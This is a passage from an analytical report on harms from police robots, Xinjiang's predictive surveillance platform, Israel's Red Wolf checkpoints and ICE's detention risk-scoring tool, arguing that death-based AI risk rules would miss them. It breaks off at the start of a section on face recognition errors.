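Amnesty and Human Rights Watch want a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people, in policing as well as in war. Such a treaty would not affect most of the machines described here, because a person fires them. American cities and states have instead mostly debated whether police may arm a robot at all.

In 2016, Dallas police became the first in the United States to kill a suspect with a robot when they sent one carrying explosives towards a sniper who had killed five officers. In November 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use robots with explosives as deadly force when lives were at stake and other options had failed or would not work. Har and Lauer (2022), in *Police can now legally use killer robots*, report that supervisor Aaron Peskin had first proposed banning robots from using any force against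 people. The police objected because they wanted to be able to use explosives to breach barricades or disorient a suspect. Gizmodo recounts that the supervisors reversed the vote after a public backlash, but the resulting ban covers only deadly force, not all force as Peskin had proposed.

Oakland's police gave up a plan to arm robots with shotguns but still intended to equip them with pepper spray. A ban like San Francisco's would also have stopped the shotguns but allowed the pepper spray.

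However, California law defines deadly force as force that creates a substantial risk of death or serious bodily injury. A robot that fired rubber bullets at people's heads could therefore break a ban on deadly force even if everyone survived. A robot that used pepper spray or a Taser usually would not break such a ban, and the people it hurt would have to rely on ordinary rules about excessive force.

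EFF considers San Francisco's rule too narrow. EFF's June 2026 proposals would bar both drones and ground robots from causing any bodily harm, including harm from Tasers, pepper spray, rubber bullets and "kinetic strikes" (collisions). EFF also wants cities not to buy armed machines. A rule about equipment can miss collisions. For example, New Orleans now forbids its drones to carry weapons, but that alone would not clearly stop a pilot from flying an unarmed drone into someone's face.

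Earlier bills set different limits. A 2021 New York City proposal, which Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended as a model, would have banned armed police robots and any use of a robot that was substantially likely to cause death or serious injury. A New York Senate bill went further and included unarmed robots that could injure someone, as well as robots used for surveillance, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2022). Of these proposals, only the Senate bill would have addressed harm from surveillance.

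The best argument against EFF's rule is that it might sometimes lead to more deaths. If police cannot send a drone with pepper spray into a room where an armed man is holding hostages, they may send officers with rifles. The UN's Basic Principles encourage governments to develop less-lethal weapons so that police need lethal force less often. This is a reasonable case for a narrow exception when someone is already threatening lives, but it gives little support to armed drones at protests, where police are much less likely to be choosing between a drone and a rifle. The Policing Project, which favours regulation, points out that supporters of armed robots also have reason to want rules, since one badly handled deployment could turn the public against robots that only search for survivors.

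Since 2018, federal law has prohibited flying a drone with a "dangerous weapon" without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration, and Guariglia told 404 Media that he didn't see how police could legally arm one. The law uses the criminal code's definition of a dangerous weapon, which includes anything readily capable of causing death or serious bodily injury. A shotgun qualifies, but a manufacturer could argue that pepper spray does not. The law also applies only to aircraft, so it does not restrict ground robots or turrets.

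Company policies are no more reliable as a safeguard. Skydio, which supplies drones to New Orleans and many other police forces, promised in 2020 not to put weapons on its drones. In June 2026, its chief executive, Adam Bry, said the company had got some things wrong and that it was not Skydio's place to tell the military what it could do. Bry was talking about the military, but EFF worries that Skydio will take the same attitude toward police.

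Several states have laws on drones. North Dakota's 2015 law bans police drones with lethal weapons but not those with less-lethal ones. Illinois banned both in 2023, and its law names impact projectiles and chemical irritants. A police drone armed with pepper spray could therefore be lawful under North Dakota's drone statute and illegal under Illinois's. Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that many lawmakers and residents were realising that no laws protect them from armed police drones and robots. That claim is too sweeping for drones but more accurate for ground robots, which these state laws do not cover.

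State bills on robots also differ in whom they would bind. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts, a bill in that state would ban armed robots, with exceptions for defence contractors and police bomb squads, and would require police to get a warrant before sending a robot onto private property, except in an emergency. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a New York bill aimed at civilians and a Montana bill that would bind local police as well. The difference matters for the school drones because a private company operates them. A law that restricted only the police could still allow the company's pilot to fire pepper spray from a drone in a school corridor.

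## Predictive surveillance and mass detention in Xinjiang

Software that picks out residents for officials to investigate has helped the authorities in Xinjiang, in north-western China, harm far more people than armed police robots have. The region is the homeland of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people. In 2014, the year of a deadly bombing at a market in the regional capital, Urumqi, the government began a "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism". The campaign became much harsher after August 2016, when Chen Quanguo arrived from Tibet to run the regional Communist Party. Over the next few years, officials sent an estimated one million people to "political education" camps.

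CETC, a state-owned military contractor, built software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to combine records about residents and alert officials to anyone who seemed threatening.

### How the platform flagged people

Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from the phone app that police and other officials used to communicate with it. The Berlin security company Cure53 reverse-engineered a November 2017 version of the app for Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). Without a password or a connection to the platform's servers, the researchers recreated the screens they could and read the source code for the rest. Someone who knew the app recognised the screenshots. Their analysis shows what officers had to ask and record, but not how the central system produced its alerts or how common each kind was.

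The platform received location data from cameras, some with face recognition, and from devices that detect nearby phones and computers. Some checkpoints had "data doors" that read the identifying numbers of people's phones without their knowledge. Drivers had to swipe an identity card to buy petrol, and the platform also drew on records of electricity use and parcel deliveries. Officials collected the rest of the data, often on visits to people's homes, and the app prompted them to enter details such as a person's height, blood type and car colour. The platform linked all of this data to the person's national identity number.

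Officers could assign a person to one of 36 types marked for special attention. A few, such as people who know how to make explosives, might interest any police force. Others included people who seldom used their front door, had stopped using a smartphone, had too many children or had collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". The app also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and Skype.

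The central system also automatically flagged people who used more electricity than normal, left the area where they were registered to live, or stayed abroad too long. It checked whether the person refuelling a car was its registered owner. The authorities called the platform predictive, although a rule like this predicts very little. Human Rights Watch found that much of the system seemed to consist of simple rules of the form "if A, then B", and could not tell whether it did any more advanced analysis.

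Under some rules, the app prompted officers to investigate people because a relative had opened a new phone account, could not be reached or had gone abroad.

An alert reached an officer's phone as an "investigative mission". An alert about unusual electricity use gave the dates and the meter reading. The officer had to find out the reason and choose it from a menu that included new appliances, renovation, farming and "no explanation". The officer then recorded whether the police should investigate in depth.

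Checkpoints worked faster. The system recognised people by their identity card, face or phone, and gave officers instructions for those it matched. The source code contained three such instructions: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

### One week in June 2017

A leaked bulletin shows what happened to people after the platform flagged them. It is part of the China Cables, classified Chinese documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and its partners published in November 2019. James Mulvenon, an expert in authenticating such documents, called them "very authentic" and said they matched every classified template he had seen. China's government called them "pure fabrication and fake news", according to Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019).

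The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017) reports that the platform sent local authorities in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons" from 19 to 25 June 2017. The Irish Times' *China Cables* gives the same total and the same outcomes for the people named.

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
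|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put under preventative surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

In the English translation, the numbers of people flagged in each prefecture add up to 24,612, 200 more than the stated total. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main finding that officials locked up 16,389 people, about two thirds of those on the list.

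Officials locked up 89 percent of the people they could reach, a higher proportion than overall, and put the rest under surveillance. This excludes the 5,508 people they could not yet detain and the 419 missing from the figures. The bulletin attributes the unfinished cases to people who had moved away, phones registered under other names, and dead people whose documents somebody else was using. It also mentions public officials and university students, who were "difficult to handle". It has no category for people who turned out to be innocent, though some of the 419 may have been.

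This bulletin covers one week near the height of the campaign, so its figures can't be treated as an average, and nobody outside the government has a full series of these bulletins. In a handwritten note on this one, the senior security official Zhu Hailun told local Party and police chiefs to examine people more intensively.

### The reasons on the Aksu List

The bulletin gives totals but not the reasons for individual detentions. Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed a leaked spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture that gives a reason for each of more than 2,000 detentions between mid-2016 and late 2018. An anonymous source had sent the spreadsheet to Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster.

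Human Rights Watch tried to verify the list. Uyghurs abroad identified 18 people on it as immediate family. Researchers found 14 of its 27 Chinese mobile numbers on WeChat, mostly with photos, names or locations consistent with Uyghurs from Aksu. They also searched court records for 20 people whose crimes the list named and found nothing, though those records are far from complete. The family identifications are the strongest check, because a forger would have had trouble inventing entries that relatives recognized.

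One entry is for a woman Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T. The platform had flagged her for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. The list records the length of each call to the second. When the researchers called the number, they reached her sister, who had heard through an intermediary that Ms. T was now working in a factory and could go home only on weekends.

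Other reasons on the list include studying the Quran without permission, repeatedly switching off a phone, travelling to another city, and being "born after the 1980s". The authorities detained one man partly because he had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s. They cited terrorism or extremism for about a tenth of the people on the list, but did not accuse any of them of committing, plotting or supporting violence. About four fifths of this group were listed because of a relative.

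### What the software decided and what officials decided

The platform mainly flagged people, and at checkpoints it could also recommend or order an action. Human Rights Watch found that police and other administrative officials decided whom to detain. China's constitution requires a prosecutor or court to approve every arrest, but neither seems to have taken part. Officials also decided when people could leave. A second leaked file, the Karakax List, contains their assessments of whether to keep people in detention and repeatedly mentions the platform.

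A flag could affect both whom officials investigated and how severely they treated that person. Under the bulletin, officials had to choose between criminal detention, "education and training", interrogation and other controls according to the number and weight of a person's tags. Officials also took a personal risk when they cleared a suspect, because the app scored their work and the authorities detained officials they considered disloyal.

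An official who had worked with the system described its use to Human Rights Watch in 2019. At first, the village committee and police detained anyone officials marked as suspicious. Later, the region set quotas for arrests, and officers rounded up drunkards, people who had argued with neighbours and people they thought lazy, then accused them of extremism. Later still, officials rarely marked anyone as suspicious. They asked leading questions, such as whether a man had been in his fields for the last few days, and recorded that everything was fine. By the time of the interview, the official said, colleagues were tired and resentful, and nobody was doing the work properly.

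This is one person's account, but it suggests that the software did not cause the detentions by itself, since officers filled quotas with people it may never have flagged. It also suggests that human review had some effect, because tired officials protected some people by doing the job badly. China's leaders had decided to detain people in very large numbers, and would probably have done so with paper files. The platform made it much easier to find people to detain, supplying more than 24,000 names in a week, and made each choice look precise.

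### China's defence and the UN assessment

China's government says the camps were vocational education and training centres and that its policies in Xinjiang are a response to terrorism. There was a real terrorist threat. The Turkistan Islamic Party claimed responsibility for attacks in Urumqi and Beijing, and some Uyghurs joined armed groups in Syria. In 2019 the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. Human Rights Watch replies that Chinese law defines terrorism so broadly that it can include ordinary religious practice, and that the government's control of information makes reports of violence hard to check.

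The programme was very poorly targeted if its aim was to catch terrorists. Only 3 percent of the people flagged in the leaked bulletin ended up in criminal detention, while more than twenty times as many went to the camps. The government could argue that prevention means detaining people before they commit crimes, and that attacks fell as a result. But it introduced the camps, checkpoints and extra police at about the same time as the platform, so even with an accurate record of attacks, no one could tell how much the platform contributed.

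In August 2022 the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2022) found serious human rights violations in Xinjiang that may amount to crimes against humanity. It judged allegations of patterns of torture or ill-treatment, including forced medical treatment, to be credible, according to the UN summary in the USC US-China Institute's *UN Assessment of Human Rights in Xinjiang, August 31, 2022* (2022). It also found reports of individual incidents of sexual violence credible. CHRD's *Unconscionably Delayed UN Report Rebukes China's False Narrative on Xinjiang* (2022) notes that the office never received a curriculum for the supposed vocational centres, though a genuine school could easily have supplied one.

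China's formal reply, *Fight against Terrorism and Extremism in Xinjiang: Truth and Facts*, rejected every accusation. It said the assessment relied on "disinformation and lies fabricated by anti-China forces", according to the South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says*.

### From camps to long prison sentences

The usual estimate of a million detainees comes from the researcher Adrian Zenz. Leaked police documents showed 892,000 people detained in 68 counties in spring 2018, and Zenz extrapolated from them to estimate that about a tenth of the region's ethnic minority population was detained. In *The Patient Labor of Assimilation*, Grose calls the estimate plausible but impossible to verify. Some human rights groups put the number as high as 3.5 million, according to the US State Department's *2022 Report on International Religious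 Freedom*.

The government closed the camps in 2019, but many people remained in custody or went to prison. Xinjiang's prosecutors reported 540,826 prosecutions between 2017 and early 2022, and Chinese courts convict almost everyone they try. In the available data for 2017, more than 99 percent of sentences were for five years or longer, and the average was 9.24 years. Grose cites a 2025 estimate that 459,234 people prosecuted between 2017 and 2022 were still in custody. The estimate relies on limited samples of sentences, and the 540,826 prosecutions presumably include some for ordinary crimes such as theft.

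More recent reports describe little improvement. In August 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) said hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims remained in prison, and mass surveillance and travel limits continued. It cited a *Financial Times* analysis suggesting that Xinjiang has the world's highest prison capacity relative to its population. SBS News' *Satellite imagery reveals 'one of the largest detention campaigns since WWII'* (2026) describes detention sites that are still expanding. Its main interviewee, the researcher Yalkun Uluyol, has not heard from his father since 2018 and says the authorities have detained or imprisoned nearly 30 members of his extended family. Relatives of other detainees gave similar accounts in Amnesty International's *China* (2025).

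It isn't clear how far the platform still guides these decisions, since most of the evidence about how it works dates from 2016 to 2019. But the state continues to invest in surveillance. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) reports on a study of digital surveillance in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong that used more than 300,000 procurement records.

### Deaths in custody

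Nobody has a reliable count of deaths in the camps and prisons, but there are serious reports that detainees have died. In 2018 a former detainee, Mihrigul Tursun, told a US congressional commission that nine women had died in one crowded cell in three months. The Chinese government denied her account. A year later, Radio Free Asia reported a police officer's statement that at least 150 people had died in about six months at one camp in Kuchar county. Both claims remain unconfirmed because outsiders could not inspect either place.

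Conditions in the detention centres make deaths likely. Grose found a Chinese officer's report of a centre in Maralbeshi county that was built for 1,000 people but held 3,695 people accused of endangering state security and more than 1,000 women. Another centre, in Keriya county, held about four times its capacity. Crowding spreads disease, and the UN office found the allegations of torture credible.

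Even the Chinese state's records might understate the deaths. The Aksu List shows that officials let some sick detainees go home and took them back when they recovered. If a detainee died at home, officials might not have recorded it as a death in custody. Outside researchers face a larger problem because the Xinjiang Victims Database has entries for about 60,000 detainees since 2017, a small fraction of the estimated million. The deaths it documents are therefore a minimum and cannot be used to calculate a death rate.

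### Harm to people outside detention

The platform and the checkpoints formed what Human Rights Watch calls virtual fences. The authorities might confine a person to a house or a registered district, or bar them from entering public places or leaving China, depending on how dangerous they thought the person was.

Several of the clearest accounts come from people police had already detained and released. Alim, a pseudonym, was released after several weeks in a police detention centre and at first went wherever he liked. Then an orange alarm went off when he entered a shopping mall, and officers took him to a police station. They told him the list changed every day and he should stay away from public places. After another alarm at a checkpoint, he spent weeks at home and stopped going to internet cafes with his friend.

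The restrictions also affected relatives. Another former detainee, Nur, said that his family's identity cards had set off checkpoint alarms ever since the police took him away. His relatives had no way to appeal, because the authorities often gave no notice or reasons.

Surveillance also changed what people said. Many former residents told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything substantial to family or neighbours, or on social media. One man said people were afraid because they did not know which apps or websites were illegal. Vague rules probably suppress more speech than clear ones, because people avoid anything that might be forbidden. The interviews are good evidence that self-censorship happened, but they cannot show how common it was, because they covered only people who had managed to leave. Nobody can run a reliable opinion survey inside Xinjiang, because people may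 be sent to a camp for their answers.

Officials treated prayer gatherings, veils, long beards and unauthorised pilgrimages as suspicious, and in 2018 a data door stood at the entrance to a mosque in Urumqi. Since officials could punish someone for having studied the Quran thirty years earlier, believers had strong reasons to give up visible worship and to keep their children from learning it. But the government was also restricting religion in other ways, so here too no one knows how many people did so because of surveillance.

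The detentions also harmed detainees' children. Human Rights Watch cites a July 2026 estimate by the Xinjiang Victims Database that more than 140,000 children in southern Xinjiang were separated from their parents in 2017 and 2018, largely because of arbitrary detention. Grose describes a boarding school in Qaraqash county with more than 450 pupils, most of whom had lost their parents to detention. A volunteer there wrote that the youngest was seven, and that some pupils choked up when asked when they had last seen their parents.

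### Red Wolf in Hebron

Israel uses a much smaller system at checkpoints in Hebron, the West Bank city where its army also installed automated turrets. Amnesty International described it in *Automated Apartheid* (2023). Cameras scan Palestinians' faces, and a program called Red Wolf compares them with a database to help determine who may pass. Red Wolf adds new people's faces without their consent, and soldiers may turn back residents it does not recognise, even near their own homes.

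The Israeli military told *The New York Times* that it carries out necessary security and intelligence operations while trying to limit the harm to Palestinians' daily lives, but it would not discuss its capabilities. Israel faces armed attacks in the West Bank, but outsiders cannot judge from this answer whether Red Wolf prevents any of them or how often it makes mistakes.

Red Wolf and the Xinjiang platform differ greatly in scale, and Amnesty did not find that Red Wolf had generated lists for mass internment. Red Wolf's main direct effect is on movement, and it closely resembles the hypothetical checkpoint that the UN's description of autonomous weapons would leave out, where a gate stays shut because of a face match and no weapon is involved.

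### What a death-based rule would register

Of the million or so people whom the authorities locked up, a count of deaths would include only those known to have died in custody, and it might not attribute even their deaths to the software that had flagged them months earlier. The count could also make the programme look beneficial. If the detentions prevented a bombing that would have killed forty people, and outsiders could confirm only thirty deaths in the camps, the programme would seem to have saved ten lives.

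A rule that also counts serious injuries would include some of the torture. But California's definition of catastrophic risk would probably not cover the platform, which is too simple to be a frontier model and caused harm over several years and in many places rather than in a single incident.

Neither kind of rule would cover the detentions themselves, however long they lasted, or the checkpoint alarms, the silence within families, the abandonment of worship and the separation of children from their families. Human rights law covers these harms whether or not anyone dies, because it prohibits arbitrary detention and protects privacy, freedom of movement and freedom of religion. Its weakness in Xinjiang is enforcement. China signed the main treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 but has never ratified it. In February 2026 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, said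 he regretted that China had not followed up on his office's recommendations. The office has published no substantive update on its monitoring of Xinjiang since 2022.

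## The US immigration detention risk score

In Xinjiang, software mostly picked out people for officials to investigate. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, has used software at a later step, after an arrest. Since 2013, a program called the Risk Classification Assessment has recommended to ICE officers whether to keep someone locked up. In June 2017, ICE changed the program so that it stopped recommending release for anyone, however low their risk. The program worked as ICE intended both before and after the change.

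### How the tool scores people

Immigration detention is a civil measure, and its accepted purposes are to make sure people attend their hearings and to protect the public. The law requires ICE to detain some people, such as those with certain convictions. It lets ICE release many others, either on a bond of at least $1,500 or without one, and regulations call for a case-by-case decision. The tool matters most for the people ICE may release.

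ICE makes its first decision within 48 hours of taking someone into custody. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, describe how the tool works. An officer interviews the person, and the program adds records from immigration and FBI databases. It then makes four assessments:

- **Vulnerability:** whether the person is, for example, seriously ill, pregnant, a victim of torture or someone's only carer.
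- **Mandatory detention:** whether the law requires detention whatever the risk. If it does, the tool recommends detention without bond.
- **Danger to the public:** a score for the number, severity and recency of the person's offences.
- **Flight risk:** a score that originally reflected family ties, property, work permits, legal representation and a stable address.

The program converts each of the two scores into a low, medium or high rating, and the two ratings together determine its recommendation. The original version could recommend detention without bond, detention with the option of bond, or release, or it could leave the decision to a supervisor. The officer agrees or disagrees with the recommendation, explaining any disagreement, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

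People rated low on both scales usually had no criminal record, though some had a minor conviction such as a traffic offence. A traffic offence and a conviction for illegal entry within the last five years were enough for a medium danger rating.

It took more than six years of requests, appeals and a lawsuit to make these details public, according to *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, first replied that it had no records on the scoring method. The researchers also asked for the evidence behind the choice of factors and weights, and received none. "Low risk" therefore means low by ICE's own scoring, which no outside expert had validated.

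### Two changes of setting

ICE could adjust the points for each factor, the severity assigned to each offence, the cut-offs between ratings and the recommendation for each pair of ratings. Any of these adjustments could change the result for thousands of people without an official reopening their cases.

The tool first became much less lenient under President Obama. In February 2015 it stopped recommending bond. ICE also made the date of entry the main factor in flight risk, so people who had arrived since the start of 2014 could no longer get a low rating. The administration had just told ICE to concentrate on recent arrivals and people with serious criminal records, and these changes built those priorities into the scores.

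The second change came under President Trump on 5 June 2017, the last day on which the tool recommended release. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) reports that ICE also made the tool refer cases to supervisors two thirds less often. After these changes, the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

Officers' habits may have influenced the tool's settings. ICE judged the tool partly by how often staff overrode it, which gave its designers a reason to make it match their decisions. Koulish and Evans found that the override rate in New York for people rated a low danger rose from about 15 percent in February 2017 to almost 40 percent in May. It fell quickly in June, when the tool stopped recommending release. They conclude that officers had in effect trained the algorithm. This is plausible, but Trump's new enforcement orders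 could have caused both the rise in overrides and the change to the tool.

The public learned of the change a year later from a Reuters investigation. Techdirt's *ICE Rigged Its Vetting Tool* quotes Reuters' finding that ICE had removed the "release" recommendation, and an ICE spokesman's reply that staff could override the tool. Defense One (2018) reported that the software now always returned "detain", but ICE's records from New York show a more complicated pattern.

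### Release rates in New York

The New York Civil Liberties Union obtained these records and used them in a lawsuit. *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020) analyses 20,433 decisions by ICE's New York City field office between January 2013 and September 2019. In 1,196 of them, the tool had rated the person low for both danger and flight risk. Hausman was a doctoral student at Stanford when he wrote the declaration and had previously worked for the American Civil Liberties Union.

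Up to 5 June 2017, officials released 348 of 874 low-risk people, or 40 percent, and offered bond to another 61. After that date they released 9 of 322, or 3 percent, and offered bond to 3. The table shows releases by year, with 2017 split at the date of the change. The figures for each part of 2017 were calculated by subtracting the other years from Hausman's totals.

| Period | Low-risk cases | Tool recommended release | Officials ordered release |
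|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 (from 7 January) | 151 | 56 (37%) | 62 (41%) |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 (71%) | 179 (54%) |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 (64%) | 29 (23%) |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 (73%) | 47 (42%) |
| 2017, to 5 June | 155 | 148 (95%) | 31 (20%) |
| 2017, from 6 June | 89 | 0 | 2 (2%) |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 5 (3%) |
| 2019 (to September) | 70 | 0 | 2 (3%) |

The release rate had already fallen from 42 to 20 percent in the five months before the change. During those months the tool recommended release for 148 low-risk people, and officials released at most 31 of them. So more than half of the fall since 2016 happened while the tool still recommended release for nearly all low-risk people.

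The tool also seldom recommended detaining low-risk people after the change. In 2018 and 2019 it did so in 27 of 233 cases and left the other 206 to a supervisor. Supervisors could release people, but the office released only seven low-risk people in the whole period.

If the office had kept releasing 20 percent of low-risk people after 5 June 2017, it would have released about 64 of the 322 instead of 9. At the earlier average of 40 percent, it would have released about 128. The tougher approach therefore kept roughly 55 to 120 more low-risk people in detention in one city in just over two years. That estimate covers the combined effect of policy, habit and software.

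The 2015 change may have affected more people in New York. Across all risk levels, the share of people detained without bond rose from 60 percent in 2014 to 92 percent in 2015, two years before ICE removed the tool's release option. But the number of cases fell by half as ICE changed whom it arrested, so the people it assessed in 2015 may have had more serious records.

### What the software did by itself

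Hausman's 2025 paper provides better evidence of the software's own effect. It uses a regression discontinuity in time, a method that compares decisions shortly before and after a sudden change. Trump's order and the resulting instructions to officers came months earlier, so they should have affected decisions just before and after 5 June in much the same way. Any jump on that date probably came from the new settings.

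Hausman found that the share of decisions to release people, with or without bond, fell from around 10 percent to around 5 percent. If that held nationwide, about 5,000 more people would be detained for every 100,000 decisions. ICE makes many of these decisions; the records that Evans and Koulish obtained summarised 1.4 million assessments.

The new setting had such a large effect because officers had been overriding well over half of the tool's recommendations to release but almost none of its recommendations to detain. ICE replaced advice that officers often rejected with advice they nearly always followed. After the change, officers disagreed with the tool only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone. Hausman suggests that officers may have gone along with the tool because they answer to supervisors, unlike the independent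 judges who use similar tools in criminal courts.

ICE changed the flight-risk scores and the recommendations together, so the study can't show which part of the update mattered most. It also can't distinguish the update's effect from that of any private instruction given to officers on the same day. Hausman had no information on detainees' race or nationality, so the study can't show whether the change affected some groups more than others.

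Some press reports overstated the software's effect. Bonnington's *ICE altered its risk assessment software to put all immigrants in detention* repeats Reuters' figure that ICE detained more than 43,000 people with no criminal history in 2017, three times as many as in earlier years, and attributes the rise to the altered software. But ICE had also begun arresting many more people without criminal records, which a change to the software's release setting can't explain. In New York, low-risk people made up about 15 percent of those detained without bond at the end of Obama's presidency and more than 30 percent soon after Trump's inauguration, months before the software changed.

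### The court case

Jose Velesaca, from Ecuador, and Abraham Uzategui Navarro, from Peru, were living with their families in New York when ICE arrested them in early 2020 and refused to set bond. They sued on behalf of everyone in their position, arguing that ICE's New York office had secretly followed a "No-Release Policy" since mid-2017, although the law required officers to consider each person individually.

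The government denied that such a policy existed, saying that a supervisor made the final decision in every case after using the tool. Judge Alvin Hellerstein rejected this defence and granted a preliminary injunction on 31 March 2020. He wrote in *Velesaca v. Decker* (Hellerstein, 2020) that ICE "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". The tool had referred more cases to supervisors in New York, but that did not explain why the supervisors had detained almost everyone.

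The order covered only the New York field office and barred it from applying stricter release practices than it had used before 6 June 2017. It did not require ICE to restore the software's release recommendation. The ruling was provisional because the judge had found only that the plaintiffs were likely to prove their case. By December 2020, the detainees' lawyers had returned to court to ask the judge to enforce the order (NYCLU, 2020).

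Hellerstein's reasoning about harm is directly relevant to death-based rules. To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely. The detainees had warned that Covid-19 could kill people in crowded jails, but Hellerstein also agreed with earlier rulings that losing one's liberty is itself irreparable harm. The government replied that detainees could ask an immigration judge for bond. Hellerstein answered that a hearing weeks or months later would not remedy the time they had already spent in detention.

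An immigration judge had refused Velesaca bond because of drink-driving convictions, so an individual assessment might well have led to detention anyway. But the plaintiffs also said that immigration judges granted bond to about 40 percent of the people who eventually got a proper hearing. If that figure is right, many people waited in jail for a decision that ICE could have made within two days.

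### The government's justification

DHS told reporters in 2018 that it had removed the release recommendation to align ICE's procedures with a Trump executive order on border security. The order called for an end to "catch and release", the practice of freeing people while their cases continue, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. ICE's spokesman said the tool could still make recommendations about bond, but it had made none in 11,185 New York cases since February 2015.

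In court, ICE said that 2,108 of its 2,477 New York arrests in fiscal 2019 involved people with convictions or pending criminal charges, and that more released people nationwide were missing their hearings. These are proper reasons for detaining some people. A government that promised stricter enforcement can also use its discretion more strictly, and detention secures attendance at hearings more reliably than release does.

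But neither figure explains the sudden change in 2017. ICE did not say that the people it arrested had become more dangerous that year, and the court record showed a rise in arrests of people with no criminal background. The argument is weakest for people whom ICE's own tool rated low for both danger and flight risk. US law generally requires an agency to acknowledge and explain a change of policy, but ICE did neither when it changed its policy by editing a recommendation table.

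### Detention without bond since 2025

Inspector General auditors found, according to HSToday, that the tool recommended detention for 339,478 people in fiscal 2022 and 2023 and that ICE released 11,754 of them, or 3 percent. This fits Hausman's finding that officers seldom override a recommendation to detain. The auditors objected that ICE lacked sufficient justification for some of the releases, including 190 of the 266 they sampled.

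The risk scores now affect far fewer detention decisions because ICE has reinterpreted the law. In July 2025 it adopted a policy that people who entered the country illegally must stay in detention, even if officers arrest them years later and far from the border, and they generally cannot ask for bond. Migration Policy Institute's *ICE's Fast-Growing Detention Network Faces Scrutiny amid Record Deaths and Alleged Waste* (2026) explains that the policy treats them as "applicants for admission" under a 1996 law. Since the tool recommends detention whenever the law requires it, a low score can't help anyone ICE places in this category.

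Hundreds of federal judges have ruled against the detention policy, according to *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* (Villagran, 2026). BL:UF's *The Supreme Court Will Hear the Case* (2026) reports that nine of the eleven federal appeals courts to consider the government's reading of the law rejected it. On 1 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to review the policy in *Rhoney v. Barbosa da Cunha*, which concerns a man who had lived in Massachusetts for two decades, had two children and ran a small construction business. Roll Call's *Trump's immigration detention policy to face justices* (2026) says the dispute has affected tens of thousands of people. The justices will also decide whether people facing deportation because of convictions or alleged terrorist ties can get a bond hearing if their detention becomes unreasonably long, according to Law360's *Justices To Review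 Bond For Detained Noncitizens*.

*ICE Detention Charts, Updated* (Sawyer, 2026) reports that ICE held 65,861 people on 5 August 2026, down from a peak of 71,078 in mid-January. More than 620,000 people had been held in ICE detention since Trump returned to office. TRAC (2026), a data project that tracks immigration enforcement, found that 70.6 percent of people in detention on 11 July had no criminal conviction. These figures reflect arrests, funding and the new legal policy, so they don't measure the effect of the risk tool.

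Thirty-seven people died in ICE custody in fiscal 2026, the most in the agency's history. A death-based rule would count those deaths but not the pressure that detention puts on people to give up their cases. The Migration Policy Institute reports that a growing number of detainees are accepting the government's offer to leave voluntarily, and suggests poor conditions may be a reason.

### A harm with no incident to report

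Systems for reporting AI incidents usually record events such as crashes, leaks or mistaken identifications. The tool had some ordinary faults that would fit such a report. For example, Evans and Koulish found that it wrongly put people with certain charges related to domestic violence in the mandatory detention category. An engineer could describe that error, correct it and look for the people it affected.

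Death-based AI risk rules would not cover the removal of the release recommendation. The software followed its instructions, officials approved each detention, and the extra detentions happened one at a time in many places. The detentions would also fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a single incident and exempts lawful federal activity.

Individual detainees had little chance of noticing the change, because ICE did not show the tool's results to them, their lawyers or the immigration judges who reviewed their detention. The effect was visible only in release rates for large groups of people.

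A reporting rule could therefore cover changes to settings as well as errors. ICE could publish each change to the recommendations and how many people it detained and released at each risk level. Hausman similarly argues that officials should disclose a policy change made through an algorithm as they would any other. The release rates would need to be national because, after the change, the New York office had only about a dozen low-risk cases per month, too few to show a trend quickly.

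ICE could have achieved much the same result with a memo telling officers to release nobody, and the fall in releases before June 2017 suggests that ordinary instructions were already reducing releases. The software made the change faster and harder to see, but it also left better evidence because it stored ICE's own risk rating beside each final decision. This allowed the plaintiffs to show that officials were detaining people whom the agency considered low risk.

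## Wrongful arrests and late releases caused by software errors

ICE's risk tool kept people in detention because of settings officials had chosen, but software can also put people in jail, or keep them there, by mistake. These errors usually harm one person at a time, in different cities and years, so each can look like an ordinary police or clerical error. False face recognition matches and miscalculated release dates show how such errors accumulate.

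### How a list of faces becomes a suspect

Police start a face recognition search with a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. Software converts the face into numbers, compares it with every face in a database of mugshots or driving licences, and ranks the most similar ones. An analyst may then choose one as an "investigative lead", which officers are supposed to check as they would an anonymous tip.

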